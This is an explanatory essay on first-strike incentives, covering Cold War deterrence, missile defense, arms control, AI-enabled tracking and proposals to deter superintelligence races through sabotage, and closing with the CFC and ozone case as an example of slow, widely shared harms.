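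Voluntary rules work on scientists who don't want a catastrophe, but Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* objects that agreed points for researchers to pause and reconsider do nothing to stop people who want to cause one. Built-in safeguards would not help much either, because anyone able to work with a deliberately weakened mirror bacterium could fairly easily undo the weakening. For now, the barriers are mainly cost and skill. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate that making a mirror bacterium would cost $500 million, while Aum Shinrikyo spent about $3 million a year on its chemical and biological weapons. Adamala and colleagues suggest that governments consider monitoring who buys the building blocks of mirror DNA, to keep the barriers high as the technology gets cheaper.

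## What made a nuclear first strike unattractive during the Cold War?

By the mid-1960s, each superpower could expect to survive a surprise nuclear attack with enough weapons left to devastate the attacker. According to Bostrom, nuclear strategists widely credit this second-strike capability with making the Cold War more stable. It removed most of the incentive to attack first, although it would not have protected anyone if a war had started anyway. An incentive to attack first turns a rivalry between well-armed states into a Type-2a vulnerability.

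### A world where striking first is safe

Bostrom imagines a few changes that would have made the Cold War much more dangerous. In his scenario, missile submarines are easy to track, and nuclear weapons are more fragile, so one explosion can destroy others over a much wider area. Missile launches are also very hard to detect, so nobody can fire back before the warheads land. Whichever country struck first would destroy the other and come through almost unharmed. The attacker might at least believe it would be unharmed, because war planners of the time largely ignored nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests.

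Even a government content with peace might attack, because waiting would leave it vulnerable to a rival with the same fear. That fear could be enough on its own, but Bostrom also describes a variation in which an attack brings economic gains, for instance because farmland has again become worth conquering.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) asked whether fear of being attacked first could push two rational opponents into war. The version in Schelling (1980), a reissue of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, begins with a man who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same thing.

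### How much fear is enough?

Suppose a country that strikes first suffers damage *F* from the enemy's remaining weapons, and a country that is struck first suffers damage *S*. If the enemy will attack with probability *p*, the expected damage from waiting is *p* × *S*, so striking first reduces expected damage when *p* is greater than *F*/*S*. If *F* is 5 percent of *S*, leaders have a reason to strike once they think an attack is more than 5 percent likely. If secure retaliation raises *F* to 95 percent of *S*, they would have to be more than 95 percent sure that an attack was coming.

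A low threshold becomes more dangerous over time. If a rival has a 1 percent chance of attacking each year, the chance that it attacks within six years is nearly 6 percent, which exceeds a threshold of 5 percent. At the same yearly risk, it would take about 300 years to reach a threshold of 95 percent.

Schelling found that two sides' fears of a surprise attack don't feed on each other if both calculate calmly and know each other's odds of attacking. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20 percent for both, neither chooses to attack. If it rises to 80 percent for one of them, the other should attack in self-defense, and the first can foresee this and should attack too. Both sides choose to attack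 once either side's chance passes 50 percent, but below that point, worrying about the other side's worries doesn't make an attack more likely.

Frightened people behave differently from people who calmly calculate the odds. If fear itself makes two armed people more likely to shoot, each becomes more frightened on seeing that the other is afraid. Governments in a crisis are probably somewhere between the two cases, since they can calculate but can only guess how likely the other side is to attack.

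A country can benefit from making its enemy's weapons safer. Schelling compares the rivals to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

### Bombers that invited an attack

In the early 1950s, American retaliation depended on bombers at a fairly small number of poorly protected bases. RAND began to study the problem in 1951, at the Air Force's request. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared possible bases by their distance from both Soviet targets and the places where a Soviet attack could start. Overseas bases were the most vulnerable, since they were close to the Soviet Union and would get little warning. The Air Force decided to bring many bombers home and use the overseas bases mainly for refueling.

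The bases at home would not stay safe for long either. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned that the planned defenses would be useless against missiles that arrived with essentially no warning.

RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) concluded that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent any sizable retaliation. More or better bombers would not solve the problem, because one atomic bomb from an obsolete plane could destroy a great many modern jets on the ground. A large but unprotected force would invite an attack, since the Soviet Union could win if, and only if, it struck first. RAND recommended about fifty measures, including better radar coverage, shelters and alternate airfields. Together they would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defense.

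Albert Wohlstetter, who had led much of this work, then made the case in public. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), he argued against the common belief that hydrogen bombs on both sides automatically prevented war. A journalist had written that ten bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers were in very strong shelters at ten separate places, the chance that one of them would survive was about one in a million.

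Surviving the attack was also only one of six requirements for retaliation. A retaliatory force had to be affordable and safe to operate in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses there and destroy targets that might have shelters. If each bomber had an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the last five requirements, only about a third of the force would destroy its targets.

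### Bombers in the air and missiles underground

One solution was to keep some bombers flying. From 1961 to 1968, the Air Force had about a dozen armed B-52s in the air at all times. This was expensive and led to serious accidents. In January 1966, a B-52 collided with a tanker over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off, scattering plutonium. Two years later, another B-52 with four bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the Air Force ended the flights.

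Missiles could sit in underground silos made of reinforced concrete. The first American Minuteman missiles went on alert in October 1962, and the United States had 1,000 of them by 1967. An attacker had to aim very accurately to destroy a strong silo. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) gives the example of a missile that would have a good chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 300 pounds of pressure per square inch, but would probably fail against one built for 2,000.

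Having more missiles also made a country harder to disarm. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each missile fired at them has a 50 percent chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to prevent retaliation. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Schelling concluded that a high limit on missiles could be safer than a low one, though he warned that this simple model was not a strong argument for an arms race.

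Multiple warheads changed this calculation in the 1970s. An attacker could now deliver 2,400 warheads with 240 missiles carrying ten each, and the Soviet Union eventually had about 300 missiles of roughly this kind. Leitenberg judged that the Soviet Union had enough accurate warheads to aim two at every American silo. The former arms negotiator Paul Nitze feared that the Soviets could destroy most of the silos and keep enough missiles in reserve to deter the United States from retaliating. Critics such as the physicist Richard Garwin replied that no Soviet leader could count on the United States not to retaliate.

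Leitenberg thinks most estimates greatly exaggerated how many American missiles a first strike would destroy, partly because nobody knew how well missiles would perform in a huge simultaneous launch. In 1983 a presidential commission accepted that the silos were vulnerable but argued that this mattered little as long as other forces were safe. But vulnerable silos gave leaders a reason to launch on warning, before the incoming warheads arrived. Missiles launched on a false alarm, unlike bombers, could not be recalled.

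Bostrom adds that a silo force large enough to survive an attack may also threaten the other side's silos, which gives the other side more reason to strike first.

### Submarines and trucks

Missile submarines relied on concealment to survive an attack. The USS *George Washington* began the first Polaris patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles, and by 1967 the United States had 41 missile submarines. Polaris missiles could destroy cities but were not accurate enough to destroy silos, so they gave the United States little reason to fire first. Schelling thought Americans should welcome such submarines on both sides.

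The main difficulty was communicating with submarines. Wohlstetter warned that an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the centers that sent them, so a submarine might survive but never receive the order to fire.

The Soviet Union's first comparable submarines, which NATO called the Yankee class, began patrolling the Atlantic in 1969 and the Pacific in 1971. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, only about four were on patrol at any time through the mid-1970s.

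In 1985 the Soviet Union also began to deploy long-range missiles on trucks, which are harder to attack than silos because they can move. Wohlstetter had pointed out in 1958 that scattering mobile launchers makes them harder to control, which makes accidents more likely. He also expected missiles on European roads to cause serious political problems for America's allies.

Friedman, Preble and Fay (2013) argue that the American combination of bombers, land missiles and submarines grew out of competition among the military services, and that the strategic arguments for having all three came afterwards.

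### Why the attacker has to find everything

An attacker has to destroy every submarine to prevent retaliation, which is hard for the same reason that intercepting every incoming weapon is hard. The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of targets. The table compares the four Soviet submarines on patrol with a force of 20, roughly the number of American submarines usually at sea, and assumes that the chances of destroying each submarine are independent.

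| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance that at least one of 4 survives | Chance that at least one of 20 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 94 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 90 percent | 34 percent | 88 percent |
| 99 percent | 4 percent | 18 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.4 percent | 2 percent |

To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 20 submarines, an attacker would need a 99.5 percent chance of destroying each one. A single surviving Polaris submarine could still attack as many as 16 cities.

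A method that finds one submarine might find many, however, so the chances of finding each one may not be independent. From the late 1960s until 1985, the American sailor John Walker and his accomplices sold the Soviet Union the keys to US naval codes. A breach like that could endanger the whole fleet. That risk is a good reason to keep several kinds of weapon, even if the United States acquired them for other reasons.

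### Safe weapons, exposed cities

Schelling described the immediate aim of these measures as "the safety of weapons rather than the safety of people". Missiles can be hidden or buried under concrete, but a city like Chicago can't. A defense with a 50 percent chance of saving Chicago would be inadequate for the people living there, but one that saved half of the country's missiles might be more than enough to deter an attack.

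Protecting people could make the balance less stable. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons would kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters, and that it would take about 60 if everyone had a strong blast shelter. Shelters would help much more against the few weapons a rival had left after a first strike than against a full attack. They would reduce *F* more than *S*, so the rival would have more reason to fear that the sheltered country might attack.

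Deterrence worked by keeping *F* terrible. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, according to Bostrom, and neither superpower could protect its cities from the other's warheads.

### Following the submarines

Even the submarines were sometimes less safe than they seemed. The US Navy had networks of seabed microphones that could pick up Soviet submarines, and its own submarines were quieter. Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep* describes how the USS *Batfish* found a Soviet Yankee-class submarine in the Norwegian Sea in March 1978 and followed it for 50 days as it traveled 8,871 miles, apparently without its crew noticing.

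*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues that American intelligence became good at tracking both submarines and mobile land missiles, and that second-strike forces were far more vulnerable than most analysts admit. Ross (2015) praises their research in *Article Review 41* but expects critics to object to how often Long and Green use words such as "likely" and "could have" when they describe what American intelligence could do.

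Following one submarine is much easier than sinking every submarine just as a war begins. Even with a 90 percent chance of sinking each of the four Yankees, the United States would have had only a 66 percent chance of sinking all four. It would also have had to destroy the Soviet Union's land missiles, which numbered about 1,600 by 1973, before anyone could launch them.

From 1973 the Soviet Union deployed Delta submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from Arctic waters close to home. Ice, shallow water and the rest of the Soviet navy helped protect them there. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, describe an American strategy that still explicitly targeted these submarines, to put pressure on the Kremlin during a crisis or early in a war. The Submarine Force Museum quotes Admiral James Watkins, then head of the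 US Navy, promising "an aggressive campaign against all Soviet submarines".

By Schelling's reasoning this was a dangerous plan, because a government that expects to lose its submarines has more reason to launch its land missiles early. Sumner Shapiro, director of naval intelligence in 1978, took a more favorable view. He believed the Soviets eventually learned how easily the Americans could follow their submarines, and that this could have helped end the Cold War. There is little direct evidence for either effect, but Soviet leaders certainly worried about a surprise attack. According to IDA, a US defense research institute, the KGB began a major intelligence effort called Operation RYaN in 1981 to look for signs of one.

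### Near misses

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo, come to the surface. By some accounts, its captain wanted to use the torpedo, and another officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it.

In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of one. The following June, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings, and some bomber crews started their engines.

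On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the error. That November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on higher alert, although historians disagree about how seriously its leaders feared an attack.

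Secure forces make false alarms less dangerous, since leaders who know they can retaliate later have less need to decide within minutes. Schelling gave this as a reason to build forces that could survive an attack in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. But secure forces would not have stopped the captain of B-59 from firing his torpedo, because the rule about *F* and *S* applies to governments that choose whether to attack, not to a tired officer who thinks a war has already started.

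### Luck or reluctance?

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary during the Cuban Missile Crisis, later said that luck had prevented a nuclear war. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied American accidents and false alarms and found many more dangerous incidents than official confidence in nuclear safety suggested. John Mueller, another political scientist, thinks a major war was always unlikely. In his view, both superpowers were fairly satisfied with what they had, and their memories of the Second World War would have discouraged another one even without nuclear weapons.

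The years when retaliation was least certain give Mueller's case some support. Leitenberg quotes Henry Kissinger's estimate that in 1962 the Soviet Union had 60 or 70 truly strategic weapons, while the United States had about 2,000. American commanders intended to strike Soviet nuclear forces before the Soviets could use them, but no president gave the order. Perhaps the presidents simply didn't want a war. They may also have considered *F* too high, since a first strike that destroyed 90 percent of the Soviet strategic weapons would still have left six or seven to use against American cities. Shorter-range Soviet weapons could also have devastated Western Europe.

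The near misses are inconclusive because nobody knows how many safeguards remained in each case. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for their radars to confirm it. But small risks add up across incidents. If there were ten incidents and each had a 2 percent chance of leading to war, the total risk was about 18 percent.

The peaceful outcome is also weak evidence that the risk of nuclear war was low. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons from 1949, and the Cold War ended 42 years later. If the risk was 0.1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout that period was 96 percent. At 1 percent a year it was 66 percent, and at 5 percent it was 12 percent. The record therefore makes a yearly risk of 5 percent look unlikely, but it does little to show whether the risk was 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Over a century, the chance of nuclear war would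 be 10 percent at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and 63 percent at a yearly risk of 1 percent.

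## Would the threat of retaliation hold against new technologies?

Retaliation will probably keep deterring the largest nuclear powers for some time, but new technologies could weaken every condition it depends on. The victim has to know who attacked, and the attacker needs something to lose. The victim's weapons have to survive, and its leaders need enough time to decide to use them. Ballistic missiles usually meet the first two conditions, because satellites and radar can often show where a missile came from, and the government that launched it has cities to lose. Better sensors and missile defenses threaten the survival of the victim's weapons. A pathogen could keep the victim from knowing who attacked, and advanced AI might remove several of these conditions at once.

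### Finding what the other side has hidden

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 policy brief from International Security, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear arsenals are becoming easier to destroy. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. They estimate that the chance had risen to about 90 percent by 2017, because guidance had improved and submarines knew their own position more exactly. An attacker who aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos would have destroyed about 34 of them in 1985. If each warhead had a 90 percent chance, two silos would survive on average. There would still be an 87 percent chance that at least one survived, and many more could survive if a large share of the attacking warheads had the same fault.

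Weapons that move are harder to hit. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press accept that finding such missiles is still a major challenge, but point to better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data links. They expect the strongest countries to be able to protect their forces, but weaker ones with small arsenals to struggle. They conclude that further cuts in nuclear weapons could be dangerous because an attacker would have fewer targets to destroy.

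Critics objected that the two had studied progress in finding weapons without comparing it with progress in hiding them. A country can jam the sensors that follow its launchers, attack the satellites, or spread its weapons over more kinds of vehicle. A truck that has been found can also drive away before the warhead lands. Suppose it travels at 60 kilometers an hour and a warhead destroys anything within five kilometers. If the warhead takes 30 minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere within 30 kilometers, and the attacker would need at least 36 warheads to cover the area. If a submarine fires from nearby and the warhead arrives in ten minutes, the attacker would need at least four. An attacker who could track the truck continuously and steer the warhead in flight might need only one.

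AI could help most with this kind of tracking. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might pinpoint mobile launchers and create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide. The ocean is hard to search because light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound. Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in ten million square kilometers, roughly the area of Canada, and a microphone can detect it from ten kilometers away. Covering that area would take about 32,000 microphones. If better software could pick out fainter sounds and extend the range to 40 kilometers, about 2,000 would be enough.

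Better software could therefore make a large difference even with the same microphones. But the submarines' owner could build quieter boats, use decoys or cut the cables. The attacker would still have to sink all the submarines at once.

### Why a shield can be threatening

Missile defense works best against a small attack, and a first strike leaves the enemy able to launch only a small one. Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads and a first strike would destroy 90 percent of them. The country considering the strike builds 200 interceptors, each with a 50 percent chance of stopping a warhead. If the rival launches all 1,000 warheads, the interceptors stop 100. If a first strike has left the rival only 100, the defenders can fire two interceptors at each and stop 75.

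| | Without interceptors | With 200 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads that land if the rival strikes first | 1,000 | 900 |
| Warheads that land if the rival can only retaliate | 100 | 25 |
| How likely an attack must seem before striking first reduces expected damage | 10 percent | 2.8 percent |

The last row applies the Cold War rule, with damage proportional to the number of warheads that land. A defense that barely helps against a full attack has made striking first look much better. The rival can see this too, even if the country with the shield doesn't intend to attack. If the rival doubled its arsenal, it could again expect about 100 of its surviving warheads to land. It could also plan to launch on warning, despite the danger of false alarms.

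The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defenses. It allowed each country two protected areas, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. The Soviet Union protected Moscow. The United States chose a field of missile silos in North Dakota, then shut the site down within months of completing it. Defending silos is less threatening than defending cities because it protects weapons rather than people.

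President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002, saying that it prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a signed agreement that had never taken effect and would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Losing that ban mattered because missiles with multiple warheads are more rewarding to attack. An attacking warhead with a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo eliminates nine enemy warheads on average if the missile inside carries ten, but only 0.9 if it carries one, so the attacker then uses up more warheads than it destroys.

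### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defense against missile attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China. The program, now called Golden Dome, has started with narrower aims. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage should combine existing systems by 2028 to stop attacks by states such as North Korea and surprise strikes on American leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, relies on newer technologies such as directed energy. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. In November 2026, the program's deputy director said that work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

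The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a missile defense system broadly matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon plans to spend $185 billion over ten years and says outsiders have misunderstood its design. Most of the difference probably comes from the interceptors in space. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, CBO assumed 7,800 satellites, which could stop about ten long-range missiles launched almost simultaneously. The satellites would cost $743 billion over 20 years, or about $74 billion for each of those ten missiles.

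So many satellites are needed because an interceptor has to reach a missile while its engines are still burning, and at any moment most satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) estimates that a defense would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat. Satellites are much cheaper to launch than they were in the 1980s, but Lair, Lewis and Stein think Russia and China could easily find effective countermeasures. The physicists Lamb and Grego see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future (*Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, 2026). They point out that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense without showing that it can intercept even one warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

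I expect the shield's poor performance to restrain American leaders from a first strike more than it reassures Russian or Chinese ones. No sensible president would risk a war on an untested system, and even the 25 warheads in the example could kill millions of people. But Russian and Chinese leaders have to plan for what the system might be able to do in 2035.

There are better arguments for a limited defense. A missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads, and shooting it down might prevent a war as well as save a city. Protecting leaders from a surprise strike also makes retaliation more reliable, which should discourage attacks. But Lamb and Grego note that some experts want a limited defense to stop "ragged retaliation", the weakened response of a country that has already suffered a first strike. The same interceptors could serve all these purposes.

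A small missile defense also affects some rivals more than others. A system built to stop 20 North Korean missiles would matter little to Russia, which has more than 5,000 warheads. China has just over 600, so it has more reason to worry about how many would survive a first strike and then get past the interceptors.

### After New START

The limits on offensive weapons have also ended. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. By August the two governments were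 not holding talks.

AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Missile defenses may therefore grow while no treaty limits either the defenses or the weapons that rivals build to get past them.

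### Pathogens and drones

Bostrom names biological weapons, swarms of killer drones and AI among the technologies that might someday make striking first attractive. A biological attack would leave the victim's missiles intact, but the victim might not know whom to fire them at. People could carry the disease across several borders before anyone fell ill, and investigators might never prove where it started.

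This uncertainty weakens deterrence less than it may seem to. A government with a 90 percent chance of escaping blame would still face a 10 percent chance of nuclear retaliation, which should deter any government that wants to survive. It would also have to protect its own people from the disease. Vaccinating them in advance would help, but mass vaccination against an unknown disease would look suspicious. But a frightened victim might retaliate against the wrong country, or mistake a natural outbreak for an attack.

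Clean air, respirators and early detection would reduce the damage from a biological attack without threatening anyone's nuclear forces. If only one country had them, though, it would have less to fear from releasing a disease, so sharing the equipment widely would be safer. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program after joining the treaty.

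Ukraine has already used small drones to attack aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. In June 2025, it smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and struck several air bases, destroying about ten warplanes by American estimates. Some of Russia's long-range bombers were parked in the open, as were the American bombers that worried RAND in the 1950s. Shelters and better guards would help, and Russia could provide them without anyone else's agreement. Such drones can't reach a submarine underwater, so on their own they are unlikely to make a first strike safe for the attacker. Drone swarms would be more dangerous if governments automated the decision to fire back, because a mistake could start a war before any leader had time to stop it.

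### Deterrence by sabotage

AI might eventually help a country overcome several of these obstacles at once. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and two technology executives worry about "superintelligence", meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. A country that alone controlled it could speed up many kinds of military research, including work on sensors to find every enemy missile and a shield to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Its rivals would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.

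Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each major power would watch its rivals' AI projects for signs of a bid for dominance. If it found one, it could secretly disrupt the AI's training, attack the project's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Governments that expected this would have little reason to try for dominance. They think AI projects are already vulnerable enough that this deterrence exists today. They suggest that governments keep it stable by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building data centers far from cities and allowing more outside scrutiny of what happens inside them.

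One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a government with missile submarines can wait until it is certain that someone has attacked, whereas waiting until a rival had achieved dominance through AI might leave a government with no effective response. To prevent that dominance, a government therefore has to act on suspicion, as governments did when they feared a nuclear first strike.

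If bids for dominance are rare, suspicions of one will often be wrong. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of making a bid each year. Intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of real bids, but raise a false alarm in 5 percent of years without one. Slightly more than half of all alarms would then be false. The real figures could be worse, because researchers can make important advances in software without building anything visible from space. There is also no obvious line between a bid for dominance and ordinary commercial competition.

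Even well-aimed sabotage may only cause a delay. If each attack sets a project back by four months, a rival would have to attack three times a year to stop its progress. Developers can keep copies of their models elsewhere and divide the work among several sites. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to a secret uranium enrichment program, most of which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war. AI companies and governments might likewise move their computers underground. Unlike hidden submarines, which make nuclear deterrence more stable, hidden data centers would make deterrence by sabotage less stable, because nobody could tell what a rival was doing or be sure of stopping it.

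Bombing a data center in a country with nuclear weapons could also start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. This makes the threat hard to believe except when a government thinks its survival is at stake. Threats of cyberattack are more believable, but cyberattacks are the easiest form of sabotage to recover from. The threat of sabotage might still make governments more cautious, and perhaps more willing to accept inspections, but it seems too unreliable to be the main protection against a race for superintelligence.

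### What governments can do alone, and what they can't

A government can deal with many first-strike dangers by itself. It can hide its missiles, build several kinds of them, shelter its bombers and protect its communications. It can also protect its people against disease. These measures don't require it to trust its rivals, and they often benefit the rivals too.

A country that gives up missile shields, multiple-warhead missiles or the race for superintelligence on its own may fall behind, so each country needs some assurance that the others will give them up too. Better technology can help countries check that the others have done so, but it can't make them willing to agree.

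Watching citizens more closely would do little about any of this, because the people preparing the attack would work for the government that does the watching. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could make wars between states worse, because the bloodiest ones have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, drafting soldiers and spreading propaganda. But he says surveillance might make disarmament treaties easier to verify.

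His own solution is a world authority that could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and could send inspectors to check. The inspectors would need to be extremely thorough. If they missed 2 percent of an arsenal of 5,000 warheads, 100 would remain. That would hardly matter to a rival with 1,000 warheads, but it could be decisive against one that had given up all of its own. Cheating is less dangerous under agreements that leave each side able to retaliate, and these agreements don't require a world government. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years with no authority above its two parties, which monitored each other mainly by satellite.

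## Can technology answer slow harms that nearly everyone has a reason to cause?

Technology can end a slow, widely shared harm if it makes the harmless choice cheaper than the harmful one, because people then switch without being forced. Until then, enough governments usually have to agree to ban, tax or subsidize something. They did agree to protect the ozone layer, partly because substitutes for the chemicals that were destroying it were within reach. Climate change is harder because people burn fossil fuels for many more purposes than they used those chemicals.

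### Nobody dangerous in it

In "worse global warming", Bostrom's example of a Type-2b vulnerability, the climate could be unusually sensitive to carbon dioxide, fossil fuels more plentiful, and clean energy more expensive. Temperatures might barely change for decades while greenhouse gases built up, and then rise sharply. For this to threaten civilization, he thinks we may also have to assume that nobody can cool the planet artificially.

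A Type-2b vulnerability depends on motives that almost everybody shares, such as money, status and convenience. No one has to want harm or be able to do much of it. One bomber in a million could be enough to ruin civilization, but the climate would hardly change if only one person in a million drove a car.

Bostrom admits that Earth's climate could hardly have been so sensitive. The air held about 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the Cambrian period, roughly ten times today's level, and a climate that sensitive would presumably have disrupted the evolution of complex life. He suggests a more realistic version with an artificial chemical, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans, which are very strong greenhouse gases. Industry might have needed far more of them, and their effect on the climate might have been large and delayed.

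### How little temptation it takes

Bostrom also offers a simple model in which almost everyone can take some action that saves them a fraction *X* of their yearly income, and civilization is devastated if half the world's population takes it. When *X* is zero, few people take the action. More do as *X* rises, and Bostrom thinks a saving of less than 1 percent may be enough to tempt half of humanity. His evidence is how little most people give to global charity, although he grants that people might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

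World output is about $14,000 per person, so 1 percent is $140. If devastation means losing half of world output for ten years, the loss is roughly $140,000 for each of the 4.1 billion people who took the action. But everyone alive shares that loss, so each of those people bears only about two thousandths of a cent of the damage they personally cause. Someone who thinks only of their own interests will therefore take the $140.

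Making people more altruistic would not help much. If everyone became willing to give up 2 percent of their income instead of 1 percent, that would prevent disaster only when the temptation fell between those two figures. Invention can reduce the temptation, *X*. If the harmful product saves people $140 a year and someone develops a substitute that costs only $20 a year more than the harmful product, the temptation falls to $20 without anyone becoming more altruistic.

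### How CFCs destroy ozone

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and damage crops. CFCs seemed ideal because they don't burn, aren't very poisonous and react with almost nothing. That stability also lets them last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and then repeats the process, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

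Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but international talks moved slowly until 1985, when Joseph Farman and his colleagues reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The *Press release* for the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry describes this finding as the shock that gave the negotiations real urgency. The loss was far greater than scientists had predicted, because they had not realized that particles in very cold polar clouds help turn chlorine into its destructive forms.

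The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared that prize with Molina and Rowland, thought humanity had been extremely lucky. In *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), he pointed out that bromine is almost 100 times as destructive to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom. If industry had used bromine compounds instead, a catastrophic ozone hole could have formed everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

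### The world avoided

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, the world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. Severe losses near the poles lasted all year. Over the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled at northern middle latitudes, where most Europeans and Americans live.

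*The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021) estimated that, without the treaty, damage to plants would have left 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon stored in plants and soils by the end of this century. The extra carbon dioxide in the air could have warmed the planet by another 0.5 to 1 degree Celsius. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at about 2.5 degrees, including 1.7 degrees from the greenhouse effect of the ozone-destroying chemicals themselves.

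Neither study estimates deaths or lost output, so it is unclear whether this world would have met Bostrom's threshold. People probably also wouldn't have kept increasing production while their skin burned faster every summer. But stopping late would have helped only slowly. One of the main CFCs stays in the air for about a century on average, so about 60 percent of it would have remained fifty years after the last leak.

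### What the treaty required

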